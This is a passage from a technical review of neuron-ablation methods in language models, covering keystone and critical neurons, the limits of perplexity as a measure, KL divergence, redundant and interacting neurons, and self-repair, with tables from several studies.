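These sets range from 22 neurons in Llama-3.2-1B to 11,483 in Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct, and usually make up less than 0.2 percent of the model's neurons. The sets depend little on the exact prompts. When Ji and colleagues repeated the search with other prompts of the same four kinds, the sets overlapped by 74 to 97 percent, depending on the model.

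They enlarged the set until the model failed, so the surprising result is how few neurons that took. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, zeroing 90 keystone neurons brought the scores on all four benchmarks to zero. Doing the same with random neurons took 144,064, about a tenth of the total. The type of matrix doesn't explain the difference, because removing 90 random neurons from any single type left every score within five points of the original.

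The table gives results for four models. MMLU and Math500 scores are percentages, and perplexity is on C4, a collection of web pages.

| Model | Neurons set to zero | MMLU | Math500 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 82.1 | 94.2 | 15.74 |
| | 126 keystone | 0 | 0 | 19.53 |
| | 126 random | 82.4 | 63.8 | 17.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | None | 71.3 | 49.6 | 11.78 |
| | 90 keystone | 0 | 0 | 522 |
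| | 90 random | 70.6 | 48.6 | 11.83 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | None | 47.7 | 81.6 | 69.17 |
| | 563 keystone | 0 | 0 | 521 |
| | 563 random | 45.8 | 58.6 | 501 |
| Gemma-3-1B-IT | None | 38.7 | 43.8 | 297 |
| | 96 keystone | 0 | 0 | 50,938 |
| | 96 random | 37.3 | 44.0 | 255 |

The scores for multilingual mathematics and programming also fell to zero in every model without its keystone neurons. But the average loss per token rose by only 0.22 nats in Qwen3-8B, compared with 3.8 nats in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. A researcher who calls neurons critical only if removing them raises perplexity tenfold, which is a rise in loss of 2.3 nats per token, would have missed those in Qwen3-8B. Perplexity rose even less in Qwen2.5-0.5B, from 31.94 to 36.95, and all its scores still fell to zero.

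Perplexity can also rise a lot without such a collapse. In the DeepSeek model, removing random neurons raised perplexity almost as much as removing keystone neurons did, but left most of the model's abilities intact. In Gemma-3-1B-IT, removing random neurons lowered perplexity. In Qwen3-8B, removing 126 random neurons lowered the Math500 score by 30 points but raised perplexity by only 9 percent.

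Similar relative rises in perplexity can accompany very different losses of ability. When Ji and colleagues removed 8,576 random neurons from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, perplexity rose by 26 percent, slightly more than the 24 percent rise from removing the keystone neurons in Qwen3-8B. The Llama model still scored 57.9 percent on MMLU and 22.0 percent on Math500.

MMLU questions have four options, so a model that guessed would get about a quarter of them right. Qwen3-8B's scores of zero therefore suggest that it no longer gave answers in a form that the scoring could recognise. Apparently, it could still predict the next word of a web page reasonably well but could not produce a usable answer of its own.

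Keystone neurons have large activations that vary little relative to their size, so they resemble the steady neurons Yavuz found in the capital-city experiment, where replacing activations with their means did no harm. Ji and colleagues tested whether keystone neurons also supply something close to a constant. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, they replaced each neuron's activations with its average over one of the four responses, or with its activation at the first token of that response. All the scores were still zero, whichever response the values came from. They conclude that the model depends on the precise activation at each token. In two Qwen2.5 models, multiplying keystone neurons' activations by a constant also did much more harm than doing the same to random neurons, whether the constant was above or below 1.

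The replacement test shows that a typical value isn't enough to keep the model working. It can't show whether the means did less damage than zeros, because the scores can't fall below zero. Perplexity might have revealed a difference, but Ji and colleagues don't report it for this test. They do report it for a related test, in which they replaced each keystone neuron with a random neuron from the same matrix. The scores were again all zero, but perplexity averaged 3,647, compared with 522 after zeroing. Perplexity can therefore reveal differences in damage that accuracy can't, although it can also understate a collapse that accuracy reveals.

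### Gains that cancel losses

Averaging also allows gains on some tokens to offset losses on others. Suppose a model chooses between two tokens at each of two positions. The table gives the probability of the right token:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 0.8 | 0.4 | 1.77 |
| Ablated model | 0.4 | 0.8 | 1.77 |

The ablation changes the model's answer at position 1 from right to wrong and its answer at position 2 from wrong to right. Perplexity stays the same, and so does accuracy, since the model gets one of the two answers right before and after the ablation.

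Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues (2024) call such changes "flips" in *Accuracy is Not All You Need*. They found many in models compressed by quantization, which stores each weight with fewer bits. Accuracy usually changed by no more than two points, but up to 13.6 percent of answers flipped. On Wikipedia text, the quantized models' log-probabilities looked like the originals with symmetric noise added. Such noise leaves perplexity roughly unchanged however strong it is, because the increases and decreases cancel. Dutta and colleagues aren't sure that noise accurately describes the effect of compression, but any change with this pattern would leave perplexity roughly unchanged, including one caused by an ablation.

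They recommend also reporting the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the two models' probabilities for every token in the vocabulary. At one position, it is

KL = Σ p(v) ln( p(v) / q(v) )

where the sum runs over all tokens v, and p and q are the probabilities from the intact and ablated models. It is zero if the two models give identical probabilities and positive otherwise, so a change at one position can't cancel a change at another. In the example, it is 0.33 nats at position 1 and 0.38 at position 2, or 0.36 on average. Across the compressed models that Dutta and colleagues tested on MMLU, KL divergence and the share of flipped answers ranked the models almost identically (a rank correlation of 0.981).

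Perplexity can itself estimate KL divergence if the test text is sampled from the original model. *CompressionBench* (Zhong, Li and colleagues, 2026) scores models on such text. Each token v appears in it with probability p(v), so the expected loss of log-probability is exactly the KL divergence. KL divergence is never negative, so no ablation can be expected to lower perplexity on this text. The fall in Gemma-3-1B-IT's perplexity was possible because the test text came from web pages, which the intact model predicted very badly.

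### Neurons that change only the model's confidence

A model's loss depends on how confident it is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković and colleagues show this with a simplified case in which a model chooses between two options and always gives its choice the same probability c. If it is right in a share a of cases, its average loss is

loss = −a ln c − (1 − a) ln(1 − c)

A model that is right 39 times out of 40 has an average loss of about 0.12 nats whether its confidence is 0.953 or 0.989. At the higher confidence, its loss is slightly lower in the 39 cases where it is right and much higher in the one where it is wrong, and these differences nearly cancel. An ablation that raised its confidence from 0.953 to 0.989 would therefore hardly change its perplexity and wouldn't change its accuracy.

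Some neurons seem mainly to adjust a model's confidence while hardly changing how it ranks the tokens. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (Stolfo, Wu et al., 2024) studies such "entropy neurons" in the last layer of several models. Their output vectors are long but point in directions that have almost no direct effect on the logits. They act through the final layer normalisation, which divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before the model computes its logits. When an entropy neuron makes the stream larger, the division shrinks everything else in it, so the logits move closer together and the model becomes less confident.

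Stolfo and colleagues examined one of the strongest of these neurons in GPT-2 Small by preventing its activation from rising above its mean. The intact neuron slightly raised the loss when the model was right, but prevented much larger losses when the model was confidently wrong. Its effect was clearest in texts where a passage of 100 tokens appeared twice, since a model can usually predict the second copy very confidently. Limiting the neuron's activation during the second copy reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of how widely probability is spread across tokens, by up to 70 percent.

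If an ablation raises the loss on some tokens and lowers it on others, the average change may be close to zero. Stolfo and colleagues therefore averaged the absolute change in loss on each token. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues later retrained GPT-2 models to work without layer normalisation and found that the neurons Stolfo and colleagues had studied were inactive there (*Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, 2025). This supports the idea that these neurons work by changing the scale of the residual stream.

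Measuring entropy directly can reveal such an effect. In *INTRYGUE* (2026), a study of uncertainty in models that answer from supplied documents, mean-ablating 30 entropy neurons consistently lowered the entropy of the generated text, while ablating 50 random neurons in the same layer made almost no difference. But these neurons may affect more than confidence. *Context Copying Modulation* (2025) compares entropy neurons with 100 random sets of neurons and finds that ablating the entropy neurons more often changed whether a model relied on its own knowledge or on the prompt. Rescaling the logits alone would not change the most probable token.

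### Predicting a text and writing one

To calculate perplexity, a researcher has the model predict each token of an existing text, giving it the correct tokens up to that point. This is called teacher forcing. If the model would have chosen a wrong token, the mistake doesn't affect later predictions, because each one starts from the correct text. When the model writes its own answer, every mistake becomes part of its input and can lead to others.

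Most of the recent evidence on this difference comes from studies of compression, which makes a model smaller by removing weights, layers or experts, or by storing the weights less precisely. These studies show how far perplexity and ability can diverge when a model loses some of its parts. But they don't test hypotheses about what particular neurons do, and they usually remove far more than an ablation study would.

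Jha (2026), in *Half the Experts, All the Code*, removed a random half of the experts from each layer of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Perplexity on held-out code improved from 5.38 to 4.82. But the model's score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark that runs the generated code, fell from 89.0 to 31.1 percent of problems solved. Jha suggests that the random half preserves the overall distribution of predictions, while small errors build up during free generation until the model starts repeating itself. This could explain why perplexity didn't get much worse, but not why it improved. Perplexity can also rise with this kind of collapse. When Jha did the same to Gemma-4-26B-A4B, its HumanEval+ score fell from 92.7 to 9.1 percent, and perplexity rose from 12.2 to 33.9.

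Perplexity can also miss the effects of smaller changes to a model. Zhong and colleagues had AI agents compress models and tested successive versions. Three versions of Qwen3.8 27B had perplexities of 3.257, 3.253 and 3.253, but answered 111, 104 and 115 of the same 150 questions correctly. In another run, perplexity improved while accuracy fell from 88 to 72 percent on mathematics word problems and rose on programming and trivia. Each subject had 50 questions, so the drop amounts to eight questions and is weak evidence on its own.

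Since Zhong and colleagues used text sampled from the original model, their perplexities also estimate KL divergence. It was about 0.01 nats per token for each of the three versions, so it wouldn't have predicted which version answered the most questions. KL divergence prevents gains and losses from cancelling, but when measured on existing text, it can't show how errors build up in the model's own writing.

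An ablated model can also fail to produce an answer that it still recognises. *The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) examines questions that a model could answer before pruning, both in its own words and by choosing from a list. After pruning, the model often failed to write the right answer but still picked it from the list. A researcher who tests an ablated model only on the probabilities it assigns to given options could therefore overestimate what it can still do.

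Repetition is one visible sign of such failures. In Ye and colleagues' study, the most heavily damaged pruned model reached the length limit on about 45 percent of its answers to financial questions, compared with fewer than 4 percent for most intact models. The overlong answers typically contained repeated or off-track reasoning and never reached a conclusion. But repetition can't explain every loss. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) reports sharp drops in mathematics and programming performance while the pruned models' text was still largely free of repetition.

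Having the ablated model generate text and then measuring that text's perplexity with another model doesn't solve the problem either. In an example from *On The Effectiveness-Fluency Trade-Off In LLM Conditioning* (2026), a continuation made up of repetitions had one of the lowest perplexities, because repetitions are easy to predict. A well-formed sentence that used the word "carrot" in an unusual way had the highest.

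### The choice of text and format

A change in perplexity also depends on which text the researcher uses. Ji and colleagues found that removing random neurons from the pretrained version of Gemma-3-1B raised its perplexity on C4 from 313 to 3,069 but lowered it on WikiText-2, a set of Wikipedia articles, from 347 to 123. A researcher who used only one of these collections would have concluded either that the model was badly damaged or that it had improved, even though its benchmark scores hardly changed.

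Comparing the rise in perplexity on different kinds of text can sometimes show where the damage is. When Jha removed half of Qwen's experts but kept those most important for programming, perplexity rose by 2 percent on code and by 131 percent on general conversation. The score on HumanEval+, a programming benchmark, stayed at about 89 percent. The two perplexity figures correctly indicated that most of the damage was outside programming.

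Perplexity on general text can be a poor guide to a specific ability. Ye and colleagues ranked six compression methods by perplexity on Wikipedia text. The ranking matched the order of average losses on financial classification tasks, but not on questions that required calculation. One method had lower perplexity than another but did worse on the calculations.

Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, found a similar reversal in GPT-2. They pruned 30 percent of either its MLP neurons or its attention heads, then measured perplexity on simple stories. They also measured how far the logit of the right name exceeded that of the wrong one in sentences like the one about Mary and John.

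| Model | Perplexity | Logit difference | Right name preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 11.5 | 2.94 | 94.8% |
| Without 30% of neurons, chosen by weight size | 74.6 | −2.48 | 17.7% |
| Without 30% of heads, chosen at random | 140.1 | −0.71 | 36.4% |

Perplexity rose at least sixfold in both models, a sign of serious damage. But it was misleading about which model was worse at this task, because the model without the neurons had the lower perplexity and a much stronger preference for the wrong name.

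The format of the text can matter more than its content. Chatbots are trained on conversations in a fixed format, called a chat template, with special markers around each speaker's turn. On the same conversations, Jha measured a perplexity of 170.8 for the intact Gemma-4-26B-A4B with these markers and 12.2 without them. This fourteenfold difference is larger than the effect of most of the prunings in the study. Leaving out the template isn't always better, though. Without it, the intact Qwen model had a higher perplexity than several of its pruned versions, probably because it was trained on conversations with markers. Jha concludes that perplexities measured in either format can be compared within one family of models but not between families.

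### What to report beside perplexity

For a behaviour that depends on a few tokens, the most direct measure is the log-probability of those tokens, or the logit difference between the right answer and a plausible wrong one. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) tests which token positions a model needs when it states its confidence in an answer. It mean-ablates the activations at one position and records how much the logit difference changes and how often the first token of the stated confidence changes. It repeats the test at a neighbouring position as a control. The logit difference can reveal a weakening that leaves the output the same, which the rate of changed tokens would miss.

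If a researcher does measure perplexity, breaking it down by token shows where the loss occurred. Prins, Punzo and colleagues (2026), in *Is my model perplexed for the right reason?*, did this for pairs of sentences that differ in a few "pivotal" words, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". They calculated how much of the difference in perplexity came from the pivotal words. A similar figure for an ablation would be

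share = Σ |ln pₜ − ln qₜ| over the decisive tokens / Σ |ln pₜ − ln qₜ| over all tokens

In the 200-token example, the share is 100 percent if the model gets worse only at predicting the answer and 0.5 percent if it gets slightly worse at every token, although perplexity is the same in both cases. Using absolute values keeps improvements on some tokens from cancelling losses on others. The researcher has to choose the decisive tokens before seeing the results, because afterward it would be easy to pick the ones whose predictions worsened most.

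Prins and colleagues found that even in intact models, the pivotal words rarely accounted for the whole difference. For pronouns like those in the example, they explained at most half of it. Prins and colleagues take this as a sign that the models rely on cues other than the expected ones. Part of the reason may also be that a changed word affects the predictions that follow it. This complication doesn't arise in an ablation study, because both models read the same text.

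Each of these measures leaves something out:

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability or logit difference on decisive tokens | Damage to the behaviour, without dilution | Damage to anything else |
| KL divergence | Changes that cancel in perplexity, including changes in confidence | Errors that build up during generation |
| Per-token breakdown | Whether the loss is concentrated on the decisive tokens | Errors that build up during generation |
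| Generated answers | Whether the model can still do the task | Losses too small to change an answer |

KL divergence averaged over a long text is diluted in the same way as perplexity, so it is best to report it separately for the decisive positions. For generated answers, the number that change from right to wrong and the number that change from wrong to right are more informative than the change in accuracy. If the intact model gets 104 of 150 questions right and the ablated model gets 100, the ablation may have spoiled four answers, or it may have spoiled 30 and corrected 26.

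## Is the whole set needed, and can a null result mislead?

Suppose a model answers correctly as long as neuron A or neuron B is working. Ablating only one of them changes nothing, because the other is enough. The table compares this case with one in which the model needs both neurons.

| Neuron A | Neuron B | Answer if either neuron is enough | Answer if the model needs both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | Intact | Right | Right |
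| Ablated | Intact | Right | Wrong |
| Intact | Ablated | Right | Wrong |
| Ablated | Ablated | Wrong | Wrong |

In the third column, ablating one neuron at a time gives the same result as it would if neither neuron did anything. Only the last row shows that they matter, so a neuron can have a role even when ablating it alone has no effect.

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, call the two cases OR gates and AND gates, and add a third, the ADDER gate, in which the contributions add up. They also compare noising with denoising. Noising starts from a normal run and damages parts of it, as most ablation studies do. Denoising starts from a run on an altered input, where the model gives a different answer (the bottom row of the table), and restores parts of the normal run. Restoring A alone brings back the right answer if either neuron is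 enough, but not if the model needs both. Noising one part at a time therefore misses OR gates, and denoising one part at a time misses AND gates, so Chen and colleagues combine the two.

### Interactions and minimal sets

Let Δ(S) be the margin that the model loses when an experimenter overwrites the neurons in S. The effects are additive if the loss from any set is the sum of the losses from its members:

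Δ(S) = Σ Δ({i}), summed over the neurons i in S

For two neurons, the interaction is the part of their joint effect that this sum leaves out:

I(i, j) = Δ({i, j}) − Δ({i}) − Δ({j})

If the intact margin is 3 and losing both neurons removes all of it, the three gates look like this:

| Gate | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OR | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
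| AND | 3 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| ADDER | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

A positive interaction means that the neurons cover for each other. Testing pairs isn't always enough to find this. If any one of three neurons suffices, then every single ablation and every pair has an effect of zero, and only the ablation of all three does damage. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, use the general formula, which covers sets T of any size:

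I(T) = Σ (−1)^(|T| − |A|) Δ(A), summed over all subsets A of T

Interactions also affect experiments that change only one component. In patching, the experimenter replaces a component's activation with one from another run. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026) show in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators* that the usual measure of the component's effect includes its interactions with other components. They prove that the contribution from interactions grows with the distance between the two activations, and that it is negligible when the model responds almost linearly between them.

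A set is minimal if overwriting it produces the effect and overwriting any smaller set within it does not. Checking only that the effect disappears whenever one neuron is left out can miss a smaller set that works. Suppose overwriting neuron A alone flips the answer, overwriting any two of A, B and C doesn't, and overwriting all three does. The trio passes this check because leaving out any one neuron stops the flip, even though A alone is enough. Yavuz's first analysis used this weaker check, and the later one corrected it.

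### Every subset of 12 neurons

Yavuz applied these definitions to two-step questions in three small models. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz patched every subset of 12 selected neurons with their activations from the question's first step. An answer counted as flipped if the model then ranked the intermediate answer above the right one.

| | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-1B | Gemma-3-1B |
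|---|---|---|---|
| Questions tested | 11 | 11 | 10 |
| Flipped by patching all 12 neurons | 10 | 10 | 8 |
| Median size of the smallest flipping subset | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Range of that size | 1–6 | 1–8 | 1–7 |
| Questions with two flipping subsets that share no neuron | 3 | 7 | 7 |

The whole group was never needed for a flip. For the Lion King question, the smallest subset that caused a flip had four neurons in Qwen, eight in Llama and seven in Gemma. In 17 of the 28 flipped questions, two subsets with no neurons in common could each cause a flip, so a researcher who had found only one of them might have wrongly called it the mechanism.

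These alternatives don't seem to come from neurons that compensate for each other. Effects within each group were close to additive: a typical subset's effect was about a fifth smaller than the sum of its members' individual effects. Only 22 of 2,112 pairs had an interaction above Yavuz's threshold, though measurement noise of up to half a logit could have hidden smaller interactions.

Separate subsets of neurons can each flip an answer even when the neurons' effects simply add up, because the answer flips at a threshold. Suppose each of 12 neurons lowers the margin by 1 when patched. If the margin starts at 3, any four neurons flip the answer, and the 12 can be divided into three such groups. If it starts at 7, flipping the answer takes eight neurons, and any two sets of eight must share at least four. A more confident model would then appear to have a more unified mechanism, even though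 the neurons work in the same way.

Yavuz's results fit this pattern. Separate flipping subsets existed for 13 of the 15 flipped questions with a margin below 4, but for only 4 of the 13 with a higher margin. The four questions that no subset could flip all had margins of at least 4.6. This analysis is exploratory because Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after looking at the results for Qwen. The questions with high margins may also differ from the others in ways besides margin.

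All these subset results come from patching, which has different effects from zeroing. For zeroing, Yavuz chose a separate group of 12 neurons per question. Patching typically raised the intermediate answer's logit by 4.1 and lowered the right answer's by 3.7. Zeroing lowered the right answer's logit more, by 5.4, and raised the intermediate answer's by only 2.7. The counts therefore show how few neurons can shift a model towards "Simba" when they are given the activations for that answer, but not how few a researcher could remove to stop it from answering "Scar". Removing neurons is closer to what Goodfire did with its 18.

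The groups kept their effects when Yavuz reworded the questions. Across all subsets, the rank correlation between the original and reworded versions was 0.97 or 0.98 in each model. On other two-step questions, patching the same neurons with activations from those questions' own first steps removed only 9 to 18 percent of the margin, compared with 152 to 189 percent on the question Yavuz chose them for. This is fairly good evidence that each group is tied to its question. But patching the groups with activations from an unrelated two-step question still removed 85 to 92 percent of the margin, so they don't carry only the intermediate answer, and much of the effect comes simply from disturbing these neurons.

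The results also depend on how Yavuz chose the candidates. All 12 had a large measured or estimated effect individually, so the selection may miss neurons that matter only in combination. "Minimal" here means minimal among those 12, and other neurons in the model might flip the answer too.

### Six neurons that each do almost nothing

A group of neurons found by researchers at Goodfire is closer to the OR gate. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama-3.1-8B for neurons that repeatedly influenced the same predictions across ten million prompts. One of the groups they found has six neurons in six layers and makes the model favour words that begin with a vowel when the previous word is "an". Given "Diagnostic services play an", the intact model's top prediction was "essential", but with the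 six neurons set to zero it was "crucial".

On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", zeroing all six neurons changed the predictions by a median KL divergence of 4.99 nats, while zeroing six random neurons usually changed almost nothing. But removing any one of the six did almost no damage, and predictions began to worsen only when several were removed. Shilov and colleagues call this "redundant voting". A researcher who ablated every neuron one at a time could have concluded that none of the six was related to "an".

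Shilov and colleagues also tested sufficiency. The six layers contain 86,016 neurons. When they zeroed all of these except the six neurons and four others that are important on a large share of prompts, the median divergence was only 0.053. Zeroing the six as well raised it to 3.15, which is less than the 4.99 from zeroing the six alone, so removing more neurons doesn't always do more damage. Perhaps some of the other neurons in those layers promote different words, and do more harm when the six aren't there to counteract them.

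Such compact groups may not be typical. With groups of up to 128 neurons, Shilov and colleagues could account for the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 percent of new prompts. The other prompts may involve larger groups, or groups that their search missed.

Single-neuron effects can also be too small or too inconsistent to predict the effect of ablating a group. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) compares the effect of ablating 100 neurons at once to the sum of their separate effects. In 90 percent of 50 such groups, the group's effect had the opposite sign from the sum, and it was typically about a tenth as large. The study attributes this to effects that cancel when the neurons are ablated together. Single-neuron scores from one half of the data also hardly predict those from the other half (a rank correlation of 0.059). Yavuz's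 nearly additive groups don't contradict these results, because Yavuz selected neurons with effects large enough to measure.

### Critical neurons

The most dramatic claims about neurons that act together come from Qin, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, presented at the 2026 ICLR conference. They looked for the smallest set of neurons whose removal makes a model collapse, using a search with two stages:

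1. They added random noise to the model's representation of a short text 100 times and measured how much each neuron's activation changed on average. They ranked the neurons by this change.
2. They zeroed the top neuron, then the top two, then the top three, and so on, until perplexity on the text had risen at least tenfold.

In 21 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the search stopped after 3 to 45 neurons. These are the results for four of the models on WikiText-103, a set of Wikipedia articles:

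| Model | Neurons set to zero | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-7B | 3 | 9.98 | 6.25 × 10²¹ |
| Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct | 7 | 5.41 | 3.86 × 10⁶ |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | 3 | 10.23 | 22,400 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | 45 | 7.40 | 101 |

In *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, a 72-billion-parameter model collapsed. Its perplexity rose about 2,200-fold, or a little over three orders of magnitude, and its scores on all seven benchmarks fell to zero. The abstract describes this collapse "with perplexity increasing by up to 20 orders of magnitude", but the rise of about 20 orders of magnitude occurred in Gemma-7B.

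Gemma's perplexity is too high for a loss of information alone to explain. A model that gave every token in Gemma's vocabulary the same probability would have a perplexity of about 256,000. The ablated model's perplexity was far higher, so it must have assigned very high probability to wrong tokens.

Qin and colleagues also define neurons unusually broadly. They count more than 1.1 billion in the 72-billion-parameter model, whose MLP hidden layers have only about 2.4 million coordinates. Most of the critical neurons belong to the down projection, so they are probably coordinates of the MLP block's output rather than of the hidden layer.

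As Qin and colleagues zeroed more neurons, perplexity stayed almost normal and then jumped. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B kept working with the top two neurons zeroed, but when the third was zeroed too, it answered "What is the capital of France?" with a string of backslashes. They conclude that critical neurons do little individually and work as a unit.

The curves don't fully establish that the whole set is needed, because the search tests only the top of a ranked list. If the third neuron alone caused the collapse and the first two were irrelevant, perplexity would follow the same curve. Three neurons can be ablated in seven combinations, and the search covers only three: the first neuron, the first two, and all three. Testing the other four would show whether the model needs the neurons only as a group. The 45 neurons in Qwen2.5-32B have too many subsets to test, but ablating each neuron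 alone, and then all the neurons except one, for each neuron in turn, would at least identify some that make no difference.

Whether a model has a small critical set can also depend on how much damage counts as critical. When Qin and colleagues required a hundredfold rise in perplexity instead of a tenfold one, the search still found three neurons in Gemma-7B, but it found no set in Qwen2.5-32B even after 1,000 neurons.

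They also multiplied the activations of the critical neurons by different factors. In Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, perplexity changed as follows:

| Factor | Perplexity |
|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 5.54 |
| 0.5 | 6.09 |
| 0.3 | 2,194 |
| 0 (zero ablation) | 3,850,230 |
| −1 | 25.8 |

The model kept working when each activation was cut by half, but not when it was cut by 70 percent. Reversing the signs did far less harm than zeroing, which suggests that the model depends more on these activations being large than on their sign. They may resemble the massive activations that seem to work as fixed biases, in which case replacing them with their means would do little harm. However, a related model still collapsed when the activations of its keystone neurons were replaced with their means.

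### When later parts of the model compensate

In the examples so far, neurons that were already active could make up for the missing ones. A null result can also arise because later parts of the model behave differently after an ablation, which researchers call self-repair. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023) described it in a language model with seven billion parameters.

McGrath and colleagues used about 1,200 prompts about facts and measured the importance of each layer in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's own output adds to the logit of the model's preferred answer, with everything else held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when the layer is ablated and the rest of the model can respond. The total effect was often smaller than the direct effect, even though an ablation can also disrupt later layers. When they ablated an attention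 layer, a later attention layer sometimes contributed more, and late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the leading answer, lowered it less. In the middle layers, these changes together restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, studied single attention heads on general text and measured the compensation as

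self-repair = change in the right token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head directly contributes 0.5 to the logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. Researchers found self-repair in models of several families and sizes, but it was incomplete on average and varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes it exceeded the head's original contribution, so the model did better without the head.

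Perhaps 30 percent of the self-repair they measured came from the final layer normalisation, which divides by a smaller number if the ablation shrinks the residual stream. Suppose the right token's score before this division is 20, of which one head supplies 1, and the stream's size is 10, so the logit is 2. Removing the head lowers the score to 19, but if it shrinks the stream to 9.7, the logit falls only to 1.96. The loss is 0.04 instead of the expected 0.1, although no later component has compensated for the missing head.

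Gong and colleagues give a clearer example of a takeover, using GPT-2 Small and sentences like the one about Mary and John. Earlier researchers had identified three main heads that write the right name and eight backup heads. Removing the main heads lowered the margin only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. When Gong and colleagues removed the main heads but held the backups at their normal outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57, so the change in the backups had kept the margin from falling more. Removing the main heads and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as removing each group separately and adding the effects.

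Ahmad and colleagues offer a different explanation of self-repair, based on their study of how models judge statements true or false. They argue that what looks like a backup switching on is often a counterweight letting go. A counterweight is a unit that opposes an earlier signal in proportion to its strength, even in the intact model. The table shows how both could hide the importance of a core neuron that contributes 4 to a margin of 5:

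| | With a backup | With a counterweight |
|---|---|---|
| Intact model (core + other unit + rest) | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 4 − 3 + 4 = 5 |
| Core ablated | 0 + 3 + 1 = 4 | 0 + 0 + 4 = 4 |
| Only the other unit ablated | 4 + 0 + 1 = 5 | 4 + 0 + 4 = 8 |

Ablating the core lowers the margin by only 1 in either case. Ablating the other unit in the intact model distinguishes the two cases, because this raises the margin only if that unit is a counterweight.

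To test their account, Ahmad and colleagues varied the core's signal in steps instead of deleting it. They modelled another unit's contribution as

contribution = own + γλ

where λ is the dose of the core's signal, from +1 (intact) to −1 (reversed), and the constants "own" and γ are fixed for each unit. If a backup switched on only after the signal was lost, its contribution would be flat at first and then jump. Instead, 68 of the 81 later units they tested followed a line with a measurable slope, and 52 of those had a negative γ, the mark of a counterweight. The lines also predicted results at doses that Ahmad and colleagues hadn't used to fit them.

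This is good evidence against a switch in that task, but the test covers only one task with a one-word answer, and only units chosen for their connection to words like "true" and "false". Gong and colleagues' findings don't necessarily conflict with it. They found that the backups contributed more as they removed more of the main heads, and that increase could also follow a line with a negative γ. On either account, a small total effect is a poor measure of how much the ablated unit normally contributes.

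### Thousands of spare copies

Redundancy can produce a null result even when nothing can respond to the ablation. In *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, Blicharz and Grunwald (2026) trained a probe to tell AI-written text from human writing. A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's internal numbers as input. This one used 9,216 numbers from BERT, an older language model: 768 coordinates of the residual stream in each of 12 layers, which they call neurons. They trained and tested the probe separately on text from each of six AI models.

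For each of the six models, the researchers selected between 53 and 92 neurons that were especially useful for the task and replaced their activations with their means. The probe's accuracy fell by only 0.03 to 0.11 percentage points on text from five of the models, and by 1.06 points on text from Cohere's. Yet a new probe that read only the most consistently selected neurons was right 86.5 to 97.2 percent of the time, compared with 90.5 to 98.8 percent for the full probe. The selected neurons were nearly sufficient for the task but almost completely unnecessary, because thousands of other neurons carried overlapping information.

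Self-repair can't explain this result. Blicharz and Grunwald changed the numbers after BERT had produced them, so no later layer could compensate. For the same reason, the experiment shows only what the probe needs and doesn't test what BERT needs for its own predictions.

Patching revealed an effect that mean ablation had mostly missed. Copying the selected neurons' values from an AI-written text into a human-written one changed the probe's classification to "AI" in 1.07 to 8.15 percent of cases, 10 to 16 times as often as with random neurons. This happened most often for Cohere, where the probe was least accurate and more of its classifications were probably near the decision threshold. Mean ablation may therefore also have done more damage than the accuracy scores showed.

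### Designs that can find shared roles

The simplest remedy is joint ablation, in which the researcher removes the suspected duplicates together and compares the damage with that from a random set of the same total size. The difficulty is knowing which neurons might be duplicates. Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component by its activation, its estimated effect and the result of ablating it alone. They therefore measure each candidate u again after removing the main set S:

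Δ(u | S) = Δ(S ∪ {u}) − Δ(S)

A backup has a larger effect after the main set is ablated, while an irrelevant component has no effect either way. In GPT-2 Small, ranking heads by how much their effect grew placed a known backup above another head 94 percent of the time, compared with 67 percent for the best method that used only the intact model. In tests on other sets of heads and another task, the ranking agreed only weakly with independent measurements of repair (average rank correlation 0.12), so it is better for suggesting possible backups than for confirming them.

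For a small set, a researcher can test every subset, as Yavuz did. This reveals interactions of every order and all the minimal sets, but the number of runs doubles with each added neuron. The 18 neurons in Goodfire's demonstration would require 262,144 runs per prompt. Testing each neuron alone, each set of 17 and a random sample of intermediate sets would take far fewer runs, and would show whether a few neurons account for most of the effect. Yavuz recommends reporting the sizes of the sufficient subsets along with the intact margin, because the margin affects how many neurons must be ablated to flip the output.

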